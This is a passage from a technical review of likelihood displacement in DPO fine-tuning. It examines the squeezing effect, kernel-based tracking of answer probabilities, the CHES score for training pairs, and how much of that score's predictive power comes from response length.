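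A different loss would avoid this. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_y), also lowers p_y, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives its gradient. The push on y's logit has size p_y, so the loss does almost nothing to a label that is already unlikely. The other logits again rise in proportion to their probabilities, but with an extra factor of p_y/(1 − p_y), the odds of y. The whole update is therefore the one above multiplied by these odds, which makes it about a thousand times weaker for D and nine times stronger for A. The odds grow without limit as p_y approaches one, which the paper identifies as a source of instability.

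In DPO, the weight β(1−a) scales down each update. With β = 0.1, it reduces an effective step of 1 to 0.05 at the start of training. Pushing down D then moves A only to 0.904, B to 0.058 and D to 0.00091. Once the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown by 35, the weight has fallen to about 0.003.

But a does not reflect how likely the rejected answer is. At the first step a is one half for every pair, so a rejected token with probability 0.00001 gets the same weight as one with probability 0.5. DPO also uses the same a for every token in an answer. A long rejected answer may contain some tokens that the model predicts with confidence and others to which it gives almost no probability, and their residuals are all scaled equally.

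At the start of training the weight is β/2, so the push is five times as strong with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. After the gap has grown by 35, the weight for β = 0.5 is only about 0.00000001. A larger β should therefore cause stronger squeezing early on, but the squeezing should stop sooner.

### The toy experiments

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the claims by computing single updates for a classifier with 50 labels and five features. They drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and used a learning rate of size 0.5. For comparison, they ran one ordinary update toward label 21, which raised that label's probability and lowered those of all the others.

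They then reversed the sign in three situations. In the flat case, every label started with a probability near 0.02, and label 42 was the target. Label 42 lost most of its probability, which spread evenly over the other labels. In the peak case, only labels 5 to 11 were fairly likely, and the target was label 11, the most likely. The probability it lost went mainly to labels 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely labels hardly changed.

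The valley case used the same weights and learning rate as the peak case and differed only in its target, label 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001. Label 11 gained a great deal of probability, while every other label fell sharply, including labels 6, 9 and 10, which had been fairly likely before the step. Ren and Sutherland regard the peak case as a stand-in for on-policy DPO and the valley case as a stand-in for off-policy DPO. All these results follow from the update formula, so the simulations show how large the effect can be but do not test the theory.

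The squeezing was stronger with 1,000 labels. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the feature norm may have grown, which would increase the effective step. They add that real vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens, so the effect should matter in language models even at a small learning rate. They may be right, but vocabulary size is a weak reason, because the number of labels does not appear in the update and a huge vocabulary with a flat distribution would show no squeezing. The better reason is that language models' predictions are often peaked.

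The effect can also look different depending on the starting point. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced the five cases in *Gradient-Gated DPO* and report that the largest change in the valley case was only about 0.000003. They describe this as extreme squeezing, whereas in Ren and Sutherland's valley case the top label's probability rose sharply. The two results are compatible if Mouiche and Bahi's classifier started with almost all its probability on one label, or took a smaller effective step. The top label can gain only the probability that the other labels lose, so if they start with very little, the probabilities barely change even when the other labels' log-probabilities fall a long way.

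Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, took many training steps instead of one. They trained a classifier with three labels and 1,000 features toward label 0 for ten epochs, to imitate SFT, and then trained it away from label 1. Labels 1 and 2 both fell, though training had not targeted label 2, and only label 0 rose. They attribute this to the curvature of the loss, but their toy result is consistent with the simpler account.

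### What the classifier leaves out

The classifier is trained with only a negative gradient, while DPO always applies a negative and a positive gradient together. At a context that both answers share, the p terms in the two residuals cancel and the squeezing disappears. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and argue that squeezing still dominates where the contexts differ. If they are right, squeezing could explain why the probability of a long preferred answer falls when the two answers diverge early. It cannot explain the falls that Razin and colleagues saw with one-token answers, where the context is always shared.

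Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when both gradients are present. He used a vocabulary of 16 tokens in which the next token depends only on the current one, again with fixed features. The preferred and rejected sequences were equally long and made of randomly drawn tokens. Training only toward the preferred sequences made the model's predictions flatter. Adding an equally strong push against the rejected sequences made the predictions more peaked, which Ren takes as evidence that squeezing accumulates over long sequences.

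The experiment's design allows another explanation. Random targets are evenly spread, so training toward them should flatten the predictions whatever the mechanism. With equal pushes in both directions, the p terms cancel on average, and the logits go up and down at random with nothing to pull them back. This random drift would also produce peaked predictions. The experiment shows that pairing the gradients does not keep the distribution balanced, but not that squeezing is the reason.

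Even with fixed features, an update on one input affects others. If a second input has features φ′, its logits change by the same vector as the first input's, scaled by ⟨φ, φ′⟩/‖φ‖². For a similar input, this raises the logit of the first input's top label, which may not be its own top label. Ren notes that a badly placed negative gradient can spread in this way, and that the damage depends on how similar the inputs are and how strong the squeezing was on the first input. Training a language model also changes the features, so the effect on other contexts no longer follows from one inner product.

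Language models produce sequences, so each token has its own context. Training against the fortieth token of a rejected answer raises the probability of whichever token was most likely after the preceding 39. Ren and Sutherland point out that the most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, so squeezing strengthens whatever the model had learned before DPO. The preferred answer loses probability only if the squeezing carries over from the contexts of the rejected answer to those of the preferred one and outweighs the positive gradient there. The classifier has only one context, so it cannot show whether this happens. Ren and Sutherland therefore studied language models to find out where the probability goes.

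## Tracking the probability of many kinds of answer during DPO

A language model's predictions in all contexts depend on the same parameters, so a training step on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for these side effects and tracked 14 kinds of answer while fine-tuning small language models. During DPO, nearly all of them became less probable, while the tokens the model already ranked first became more probable. The squeezing effect would produce this pattern, but the experiments do not rule out other causes.

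### One update as a product of three factors

Suppose the model takes one training step on the token y in a context u. To first order in the learning rate η, the log-probabilities of all V tokens in another context o change by

Δ log π(·|o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o,u) G(u)

The factor G(u) is the classifier residual p − e_y for the model's prediction in context u. It determines which logits the step changes in u, and how strongly.

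K(o,u) is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), a V × V matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the parameter gradients of token i's logit in o and token j's logit in u. A gradient step that pushes token j's logit in u moves token i's logit in o in proportion to this entry. If the two contexts use the parameters in unrelated ways, the entries are close to zero and training on one barely affects the other.

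A(o) depends only on the model's current prediction in o. It turns logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each one.

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in u, and a step trains toward the first, the residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If η is 1 and K is half the identity matrix, the logits in o change by 0.2, −0.15 and −0.05. If the probabilities in o are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weighted average of these changes is −0.05, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of 0.25, −0.10 and 0. Training away from the first token would reverse all the signs.

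When the classifier's features are fixed, K is the inner product of the two feature vectors times the identity matrix, so pushing on one token's logit changes only that token's logit on other inputs. In a language model, K need not be diagonal, so the push can also change other tokens' logits.

An answer has many tokens, and SFT and DPO both use teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token from the training answer's own earlier tokens and not from tokens it has chosen itself. Every position is then a classification problem with its own context. The change at one position of an observed answer is a sum over all the tokens of the trained answer. For a DPO pair it becomes

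Δ log π(·|o) ≈ −η A(o) [ Σ K(o,u+) G(u+) − Σ K(o,u−) G(u−) ]

where the first sum runs over the positions of the preferred response and the second over those of the rejected one. Both residuals carry the weight β(1−a). The first sum raises answers that resemble the preferred response, as measured by K, and the second lowers answers that resemble the rejected one.

Yuan and colleagues' entanglement condition contains the same kernel. Their inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ equals G(u+)ᵀ K(u+,u−) G(u−) summed over all pairs of positions, without the weight. The kernel therefore governs both how much training against the rejected response lowers the probability of the preferred one and how the probabilities of answers outside the pair change.

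### The assumption that relative influence is stable

The formula describes a single step, but a training run has thousands, and K changes as the parameters change. Theoretical work often assumes that K stays constant. Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that when the model trains on one input, the relative influence on all the other inputs stays fairly stable.

They tested this first on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took 20 images of each digit and measured the size of K for every pair of images at each of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The sizes changed considerably, but the ranking of pairs by size changed little after the first few dozen epochs. For instance, a training step on a 4 continued to strongly influence predictions for a 9. K also changed far less late in training, the phase that most resembles fine-tuning.

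Computing K for a language model is too expensive, because it requires a gradient over all the parameters for every token in the vocabulary. They used a lower bound instead. The size of a matrix product cannot exceed the product of the sizes, so

‖Δ log π‖² ≤ η² ‖A‖² ‖K‖² ‖G‖²

Dividing by ‖A‖²‖G‖² gives a lower bound on η²‖K‖² made up of quantities they could track. They report that this bound and the average direction of the changes stayed relatively stable during both SFT and DPO.

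This second check is much weaker than the first. K can change a lot while staying above a flat lower bound. The bound is also computed from the observed changes in log-probability, so it cannot independently confirm that K explains them. The formula is best used as a guide to which answers should move together, and in which direction.

### The answers they tracked

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 random training examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. SFT used the prompts and preferred responses, and DPO used the full pairs.

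Nobody can follow the probability of every possible answer, so the researchers picked 500 of the training prompts and prepared a set of answers to each. The set included both responses in the preference pair, the model's own answer before fine-tuning, and ChatGPT's rewrites of both responses. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the words, and others kept the form but changed the meaning. The set also had preferred responses to unrelated prompts, a random English sentence, and strings of shuffled words. Every 25 updates, the researchers recorded the average log-probability of each kind of answer across the 500 prompts.

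| Kind of answer | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Falls after a short rise |
| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls fastest |
| Rephrasings of the preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred response |
| Preferred responses to other training prompts | Rise, but more slowly than the right one | Fall |
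| Preferred responses to test prompts | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall |
| Random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls |
| Shuffled words | Fall throughout | Fall, much faster than in SFT |

### What SFT did

In SFT, the preferred response's average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90. Similar answers also rose at first, as expected with a large K, but later declined. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline to the residual, which shrinks as the model becomes confident in the preferred response. The upward pull on similar answers shrinks with it, until a general downward pressure outweighs that pull. They say this pressure arises because probabilities must sum to one.

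This has to work token by token. Each step lowers the probability of every token except the correct one in the training context, and K carries some of that change to other contexts. It cannot work at the level of whole answers, because a preferred response with a log-probability of −90 still has almost no probability, so its gain takes practically nothing from other answers.

The shuffled words support this reading. They look little like real text, so K should give them almost no upward pull, and their probability fell from the start. The random sentences also fit, since on average their probability began to fall earlier than that of preferred responses to test prompts, which are closer in style to the training answers.

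The probability of preferred responses to other training prompts kept rising, even when measured after the wrong prompt. The model trained on each response under its own prompt, and part of the resulting gain evidently carried over to other prompts through K. Ren and Sutherland suggest that SFT may encourage one type of hallucination in this way, where a model answers one question with material it learned for another.

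### What DPO did

During DPO, the probability of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, and the probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings. The preferred response's rephrasings also fell more slowly than the rejected response's, though training included neither set of rephrasings. These orderings held on both datasets and across the model sizes compared. They all follow from the two sums in the DPO formula, because the direct push on an answer is stronger than the push that reaches it through K.

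The orderings do not explain why every kind of answer lost probability. The upward and downward pushes start with equal weight, so one would expect answers close to the preferred response to gain probability. Ren and Sutherland consider the indirect push from the rejected response too weak to lower so many different answers so quickly. Even shuffled words, which resemble neither response, lost probability much faster than they did in SFT at the same learning rate. That comparison is rough because DPO multiplies its gradients by β(1−a) and the usual optimizers then rescale them, so equal learning rates do not mean equal step sizes.

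To find out where the probability had gone, they measured the model's top choices, since the tracked answers had average log-probabilities of −100 or lower and so held hardly any probability to begin with. At each position of the preferred response, they took the token that the model considered most likely given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. This greedy-decoding log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, faster than the log-likelihood of the preferred response had risen during SFT.

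For an answer of 100 tokens, that would mean the typical probability of the top token rose from about 0.32 to 0.53, so the model became much more certain of its first choice at each position. However, these top choices do not form an answer that the model would write, because each one is conditioned on the preferred response's earlier tokens and not on the previous top choices.

Some tokens of the preferred response are already the model's first choice, and squeezing should raise their probability as it does for any other top token. If the probability of the whole response falls, the drop must come from its less expected tokens, which often carry its content. Ren and Sutherland did not separate the two groups, though doing so would have directly tested their explanation.

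The measurement shows that predictions became more peaked during DPO. It is weaker evidence that squeezing was the cause, because the random drift that could explain Ren's 16-token experiment would also sharpen a softmax distribution.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the measurement on Pythia-410M, the smallest of the original models, with Anthropic-HH. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the preferred response by 11.90 and that of the rejected response by 26.35, and raised that of the most likely tokens by 5.85. All three changes were in the same direction as Ren and Sutherland's, but the gain for the most likely tokens was about a ninth of the 50 units they reported. The size of the effect depends on the model and the training settings.

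### Longer SFT before DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Anthropic-HH after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate throughout. The tracked answers lost probability faster during DPO when the model had received more SFT.

In the classifier, more peaked predictions explained this harm better than less likely rejected responses did. Ren and Sutherland found that a language model's predictions become more peaked during SFT. They tracked ‖A‖², which equals V − 2 + V Σ_j p_j² and so rises with the sum of squared probabilities, the same sum that sets the cut-off below which the classifier's labels lose probability. ‖A‖² rose fastest in the contexts of the preferred responses, which were the training targets.

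The algebraic argument of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also partly fits the result, since longer SFT on the preferred responses brings the reference model closer to their distribution. But the argument covers only answers typical of the reference model, so it doesn't explain why the probability of shuffled words also fell faster.

### Repetitive output

After long DPO training, models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. Ren and Sutherland give several examples, including a reply that thanks the user again and again and a long chain of nearly identical questions. They propose that squeezing causes this. As the top token's probability rises at each position, the model samples other tokens less often, and a sequence of most likely tokens easily falls into a loop. They add that the problem could compound when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers.

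This is plausible, but they did not test it. They did not count repetitive answers at different stages of training or check whether prompts with the sharpest predictions produced more of them. The greedy-decoding log-likelihood also cannot show looping, because it follows the preferred response's wording at every step.

### Training on both answers before DPO

If, as Ren and Sutherland propose, the harm comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely, raising the probability of the rejected responses first should reduce it. They therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, and then ran DPO as usual. Although this SFT step teaches the model answers that people judged worse, they expected DPO to push those answers down again without difficulty, because its weight 1−a stays large while the model fails to separate a pair.

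They tested the modified procedure on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. During SFT, the probability of the preferred response changed in nearly the same way as in the standard procedure, while the rejected response became far more likely. Once DPO began, the probabilities of all the tracked answers fell more slowly than in the standard run. The greedy-decoding log-likelihood dropped sharply at first, presumably because many of the top tokens now belonged to rejected responses, and it ended well below its level in the standard run. The log-probabilities on UltraFeedback followed a similar pattern, except that the greedy-decoding log-likelihood rose slowly at the start of DPO.

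Both versions of the model got two epochs of SFT followed by the same DPO training, then answered 1,000 test questions. For each question, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku picked the more helpful of the two answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model trained on both answers won.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
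| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on the rejected responses. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred it. They also preferred its four-epoch version to its two-epoch and six-epoch versions, though Claude's preference was slight.

The evidence is weak. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.016, so the 0.515 win rate from Claude's judgments after two epochs is indistinguishable from a tie. The judges also disagree widely on the size of the improvement. The quality comparison covers one small model and one dataset, and both judges are small by current standards. Ren and Sutherland say that repetitive answers were less common with the new method, but they left those answers out of the comparisons, so the win rates cannot confirm this.

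A better result also does not show that less squeezing was the cause. Training on both answers doubles the number of SFT examples and changes the reference model that DPO uses. Tajwar and colleagues' argument about the reference model also predicts a smaller fall in probability when that model resembles a mixture of preferred and rejected responses. A run with SFT on the preferred responses and an equal number of unrelated answers would have helped separate these explanations.

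### What Ren's thesis adds

In his thesis, Ren returned to the problem that squeezing cancels at contexts the two answers share. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't", the two answers' updates cancel fully only at the first token. Ren concludes that squeezing has to build up over later tokens and many training steps.

He describes three effects on the probability of a preferred response. Training on the response itself raises its probability strongly. Training against the rejected response to the same prompt lowers it, but more weakly, because K between two different answers is usually smaller than K between an answer and itself. Training against the rejected responses to all the other prompts also lowers it. Each of these has little effect, but there are thousands of them, and he argues that their combined effect eventually outweighs the increase from training on the preferred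 response.

The preferred responses to those other prompts act through the same kernel, but Ren treats their influence as negligible. He argues that positive updates scatter in many directions, since different prompts have different right answers, while negative updates add up because they all favour whichever tokens are already most likely.

Ren also found support for this by using shuffled words as the earlier tokens. The greedy-decoding log-likelihood still rose consistently during DPO, so the sharpening reached contexts that no training pair contained. But the third force cannot be necessary for the preferred response's probability to fall, because Razin and colleagues saw it fall when training on a single prompt, where there are no other rejected responses.

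Ren is also more cautious about the remedy. He considers SFT on rejected responses generally safe when they are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, but risky when they contain sensitive or harmful material. As alternatives, he suggests removing such material first, cutting the responses into small pieces, or running SFT on a varied set of acceptable answers so that the rejected response is no longer in a low-probability region. He reports no tests of these alternatives.

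Ren describes the evidence as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It also covers only off-policy DPO. In on-policy training the answers change from round to round, which makes it hard to follow a fixed set of them. Ren and Sutherland left that case to future work.

The thesis also covers reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question, checks which are correct, then raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the wrong ones. Ren sampled eight answers to each of 40 mathematics questions and applied one large update. For most questions, the correct answers gained more probability when he ignored the wrong ones. GRPO's wrong answers come from the model itself, so they are not especially unlikely, and he attributes the smaller gain from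 including them mainly to their overlap with correct answers. A wrong solution often contains correct steps, and lowering its probability also lowers the probability of the same steps in correct solutions.

*SPS* (2026) reports that squeezing also occurs in GRPO and makes the model's answers less varied as training continues. The two findings are compatible, because even an answer the model sampled can contain unlikely tokens.

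To find the harmful tokens, Ren replaced the eNTK with a score that takes less compute, the inner product of two tokens' residuals multiplied by the inner product of their contexts' hidden embeddings. A pushed-down token should be harmful if its average score against the tokens of correct answers is high. He ranked competition mathematics questions once by this score and once by how little their correct answers gained. For two models of 1.5 billion parameters, the top ten questions in the two rankings overlapped by 50% and 60%, compared with about 20% for a random ranking. The score needs only the hidden embeddings and the model's predictions, so it can be used to identify these questions before training starts.

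## Scoring which training pairs lower the preferred answer's probability

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about DPO that gives the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. Most of its terms are products of the kind Ren used to score tokens, one for every pair of token positions. They simplified the theorem to get a single number for each training pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. In their experiments, DPO made the preferred responses less likely when run on high-scoring pairs and more likely when run on low-scoring pairs. But the score also depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses, and the experiments do not separate the effects of length from those of similarity.

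### Two sums of inner products

The preferred answer loses probability when the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient. Each gradient covers all of a model's parameters, so it is hard to tell from this condition what kind of pair will meet it. Razin and colleagues made the condition more concrete with a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It treats the hidden embedding of every context as free parameters, rather than as the output of a network, and the only other parameters are the unembeddings. They also assumed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero, in which the first-order equations become exact.

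As in the classifier, a token's gradient with respect to the unembeddings is then the residual multiplied by the hidden embedding of the token's context, with the sign reversed. The inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the residuals times the inner product of the hidden embeddings. For two whole answers, the inner product becomes a double sum over positions.

Let h+_k be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred response, and h−_k the same for the rejected one. Theorem 3 covers training on a single pair. With the DPO loss, and for answers that begin with different tokens, it gives

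d/dt log π(y+|x) = β(1−a) [ m + S + Σ_j Σ_k α+_jk ⟨h+_j, h+_k⟩ − Σ_j Σ_k α−_jk ⟨h+_j, h−_k⟩ ]

The first double sum covers all pairs of positions in the preferred response. It equals the squared length of that response's gradient with respect to the unembeddings, so it can only push the probability up. The second pairs every position in the preferred response with every position in the rejected one, and it pushes the probability down whenever it is positive. Each α is between −2 and 2. Theorem 3 allows answers of any length, although Jian and colleagues describe this analysis as limited to one-token answers.

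The terms m and S come from training the hidden embeddings, and m is never negative. After the first token, the two answers have different contexts. Each context has its own free embedding in this model, so training against the rejected answer cannot change the preferred answer's later embeddings. The two answers share only the prompt's embedding, from which the model predicts both first tokens. S contains the effects of training this shared embedding that can lower the preferred answer's probability.

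Suppose the unembeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, which is (1, 0). A step of that size changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the logit of "No", so whether "No" becomes less likely depends on which change is larger.

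Razin and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why one-token answers can lose probability to tokens with the opposite meaning. They split the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair they measured.

### Setting the coefficients to one

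Each α is the inner product of the residuals at two positions. No residual is longer than √2, so α lies between −2 and 2.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a position where the preferred response has A, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at a position in the rejected response. If the rejected token is also A, the coefficient is 0.62. Pushing down the rejected token then lowers A's probability in the preferred response too, and the effect is larger the more similar the two contexts are. If the rejected token is B, the coefficient is −0.18, and pushing it down slightly raises A's probability in the preferred response by making B less likely there.

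Computing every coefficient would require the model's full predictions at every position. Razin and colleagues instead measured the coefficients' signs for three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. On average more than 69% were positive. They therefore set all of them to one and dropped m and S. The double sums then collapse. If s+ is the sum of the preferred response's hidden embeddings and s− the sum of the rejected response's, what remains, with its sign reversed, is

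CHES = ⟨s+, s−⟩ − ‖s+‖²

A higher CHES score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

Setting all the coefficients to one is a drastic simplification. They could all equal one only if every residual were the same vector of length one, which is impossible when the tokens differ. The simplification reverses the sign of many of the remaining 31% and gives too much weight to tokens the model already predicts well. A token with probability 0.99 has a residual at most 0.014 long, so its coefficient with any other token is at most 0.02. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the share of negative coefficients is not negligible, and they justify the simplification by the score's success in experiments.

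Without m and S, a score of zero does not mark the point where the preferred answer's probability stops rising and starts falling, so the score can only rank pairs. It cannot rank pairs of one-token answers, because both answers have the prompt as their only context, which makes s+ equal to s− and the score always zero. Razin and colleagues saw large drops in the preferred answer's probability in such pairs, so the unembedding terms that CHES omits can be enough to cause displacement.

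### What the score measures

The formula can also be written as

CHES = ⟨s+, s− − s+⟩

This form compares the difference between the two summed embeddings with the direction of the preferred answer's sum, s+. The table uses two-dimensional vectors, which are enough to show how the score behaves, though real hidden embeddings have a thousand or more dimensions. In every row, s+ is (3, 1). The cosine measures how similar the directions of two vectors are, and equals 1 when they point the same way.

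| s− | CHES | Cosine between s+ and s− |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 0.997 |
| (1, 3) | −4 | 0.60 |
| (6, 2) | 10 | 1.00 |
| (6, 6) | 14 | 0.89 |

Identical answers correctly score zero, since their gradients cancel and DPO changes nothing. Moving from (4, 1) to (1, 3) makes the rejected answer less like the preferred one and lowers the score, as the name "similarity" suggests.

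The last two rows fit the name less well. The vector (6, 2) points in the same direction as s+ but is twice as long, and it scores 10. The vector (6, 6) points in a different direction and scores higher still. The score depends on how much further s− extends along the direction of s+ than s+ itself does. Both the direction and the size of s− therefore affect the score, and a sum of hidden embeddings usually grows with every token added.

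The score also depends on which answer is preferred. Swapping the answers in the second row, so that s+ is (4, 1) and s− is (3, 1), changes the score from 3 to −4. The scores for the two orderings of a pair always add up to −‖s+ − s−‖², so at most one of them can be positive. Edit distance and the cosine, by contrast, give the same value in either order.

### The percentile experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the score by ranking each dataset's pairs with it and training on slices of the ranking. They used 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-judged pairs in AlpacaFarm, leaving out pairs with empty text or very long prompts. For each model, they took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They ran one epoch of DPO on each slice separately, with β = 0.1 and a batch size of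 32, which gave 16 updates per run. They then measured the change in the mean log-probability of the slice's preferred responses, averaged over three runs.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the slices by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, for every model. The probability of preferred responses fell sharply in the highest-scoring slices and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Five slices can be ordered in 120 ways, so repeated exact matches are very unlikely to be chance. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, at five times and half the original learning rate, and with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers.

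Razin and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: a normalized edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to drops in the preferred answer's probability, and the inner product of the two hidden embeddings that the model computes after reading each complete answer. Neither measure predicted displacement. The preferred answers gained probability in almost every subset chosen by these measures, and the few drops were small. Razin and colleagues conclude that the effect Pal and colleagues found in controlled settings does not carry over to ordinary datasets.

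This shows that CHES can sort a dataset into parts that behave differently under DPO. It is less direct evidence of how well the score picks out individual pairs in a mixed dataset, because each run trained only on pairs with similar scores. In a mixed dataset, low-scoring pairs might offset the effect of a high-scoring one.

### How much of the result is answer length

Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs, and often shorter in low-scoring pairs. They attribute this to the tendency of current models' hidden embeddings to have positive inner products regardless of the text. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between different answers' embeddings were positive. Each extra token in the rejected response therefore usually increases ⟨s+, s−⟩.

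A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose every inner product had the same positive value μ, so that the content of the answers made no difference at all. With L+ tokens in the preferred response and L− in the rejected one, the score would be

CHES = μ L+ (L− − L+)

If every token had the same hidden state, the CHES score for a given rejected response would be largest when the preferred response is half as long. The score would be most negative when a long preferred response is paired with a very short rejected one.

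The examples that Razin and colleagues print from the two ends of the ranking are what a score based only on length would select. For Gemma-2B, the ten highest-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback include a tutorial on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B, they include a word problem about the price of birdhouses, with 210 tokens against 425. The pairs near the bottom include a recipe for crab bisque for Llama-3-8B, with 508 tokens against 16, and an airplane seating chart for OLMo-1B, with 483 against 93. These are only a few examples, and training cut off the longest inputs at 512 tokens.

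The birdhouse pair also shows that a pair can score high even when few readers would call its answers similar. The preferred solution restates the question, works out the cost of the wood, adds the profit and reaches the right answer of $32. The rejected one sets up a chain of unnecessary proportions and unknowns.

Length could still be a real cause of displacement, since long responses tend to have large gradients and the preferred response's probability can fall only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. But then counting tokens might predict displacement about as well as CHES does. Razin and colleagues report no comparison with a rule based on length alone. The two measures that CHES beat are poor substitutes for such a rule, because the inner product of the final embeddings involves no sum over tokens, and normalizing an edit distance usually removes most of the effect of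 length.

The displacement measure may also favour the score. The same change in log-probability per token produces a larger total change in a longer response. The lowest-scoring pairs have the longest preferred responses, which would make their gains look larger. Measuring the change per token would remove this effect.

For cases where length should not count, Razin and colleagues define a length-normalized score:

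normalized CHES = ⟨s+, s−⟩ / (L+ L−) − ‖s+‖² / L+²

The length-normalized CHES score averages each answer's hidden embeddings instead of summing them. Suppose the preferred response has two tokens whose embeddings sum to s+ = (6, 2), and the rejected one has four whose embeddings sum to s− = (12, 4). The raw score is 40, but both averages are (3, 1), so the normalized score is zero. "Unintentional Unalignment" used the normalized score to filter data for refusal training, since selecting by the raw score would have favoured pairs with long preferred responses. Its percentile experiment, however, used the raw score. Repeating that experiment with the normalized score, or with slices matched for length, would show how much of the prediction comes from the content of the embeddings rather than from response length.

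### Two solutions with the same opening

Pairs of worked solutions to a mathematics problem often share a long opening and then diverge. For these, the formula can be split at the point where they part. Let u be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the contexts that the two solutions share, and let t+ and t− be the sums over the rest. Then s+ = u + t+ and s− = u + t−, and

CHES = ⟨u + t+, t− − t+⟩

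The shared opening cancels from the difference between the two answers' summed hidden states but stays in the preferred answer's sum, so it multiplies the effect of whatever follows. Suppose all inner products equal μ and two solutions share 200 contexts, after which the preferred one has 50 more and the rejected one 60. The score is 250 × 10 × μ = 2,500μ, compared with 500μ without the shared opening. If the preferred solution has 60 more and the rejected one 50, the score is 260 × (−10) × μ = −2,600μ, so a few extra lines of working can reverse the sign.

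The multiplication by the shared opening in CHES reflects a real effect. DPO's two gradients cancel on the shared tokens, but updates from the diverging parts still change those tokens' probabilities, which count toward the probability of the preferred response. CHES probably exaggerates this effect because it sets every token's coefficient to one. Openings that restate the problem or follow a standard method are easy to predict, so their true coefficients are close to zero.

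Even a score of 2,500μ is small compared with the extremes of the ranking. By the same rough formula, the birdhouse pair scores about 45,000μ and the bisque pair about −250,000μ. Two solutions that differ only in a digit near the end would score close to zero, so the raw score would rank them between these extremes. Pal and colleagues had identified such pairs as the hardest for DPO.

The normalized score should rank pairs of nearly identical solutions near the top. Their average embeddings are also nearly identical, so they again score close to zero, but most other pairs should now score lower. If the two averages in a pair have about the same length, any difference in their direction makes the score negative. The raw score ranks near-identical pairs differently, and such pairs are common in mathematics data, so a developer filtering that data would have to choose between the two scores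 without evidence.

Theorem 3 gives another reason for caution because it assumes that the answers begin with different tokens. Razin and colleagues note that when answers share an opening, the unembedding terms depend on the first tokens that differ. If two solutions first differ at a digit, S depends on the unembeddings of the two digits. If these are similar, S could be the main factor lowering the preferred solution's probability, and CHES leaves it out.

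Razin and colleagues note that several papers found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that nearly any displacement is catastrophic in that setting, because only a few of the possible answers are correct. But neither they nor the other work discussed so far measured CHES on a dataset of mathematical solutions. The closest evidence is Ren's ranking of competition questions, which concerned reinforcement learning and used a score that keeps the residuals.

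### Effects between pairs

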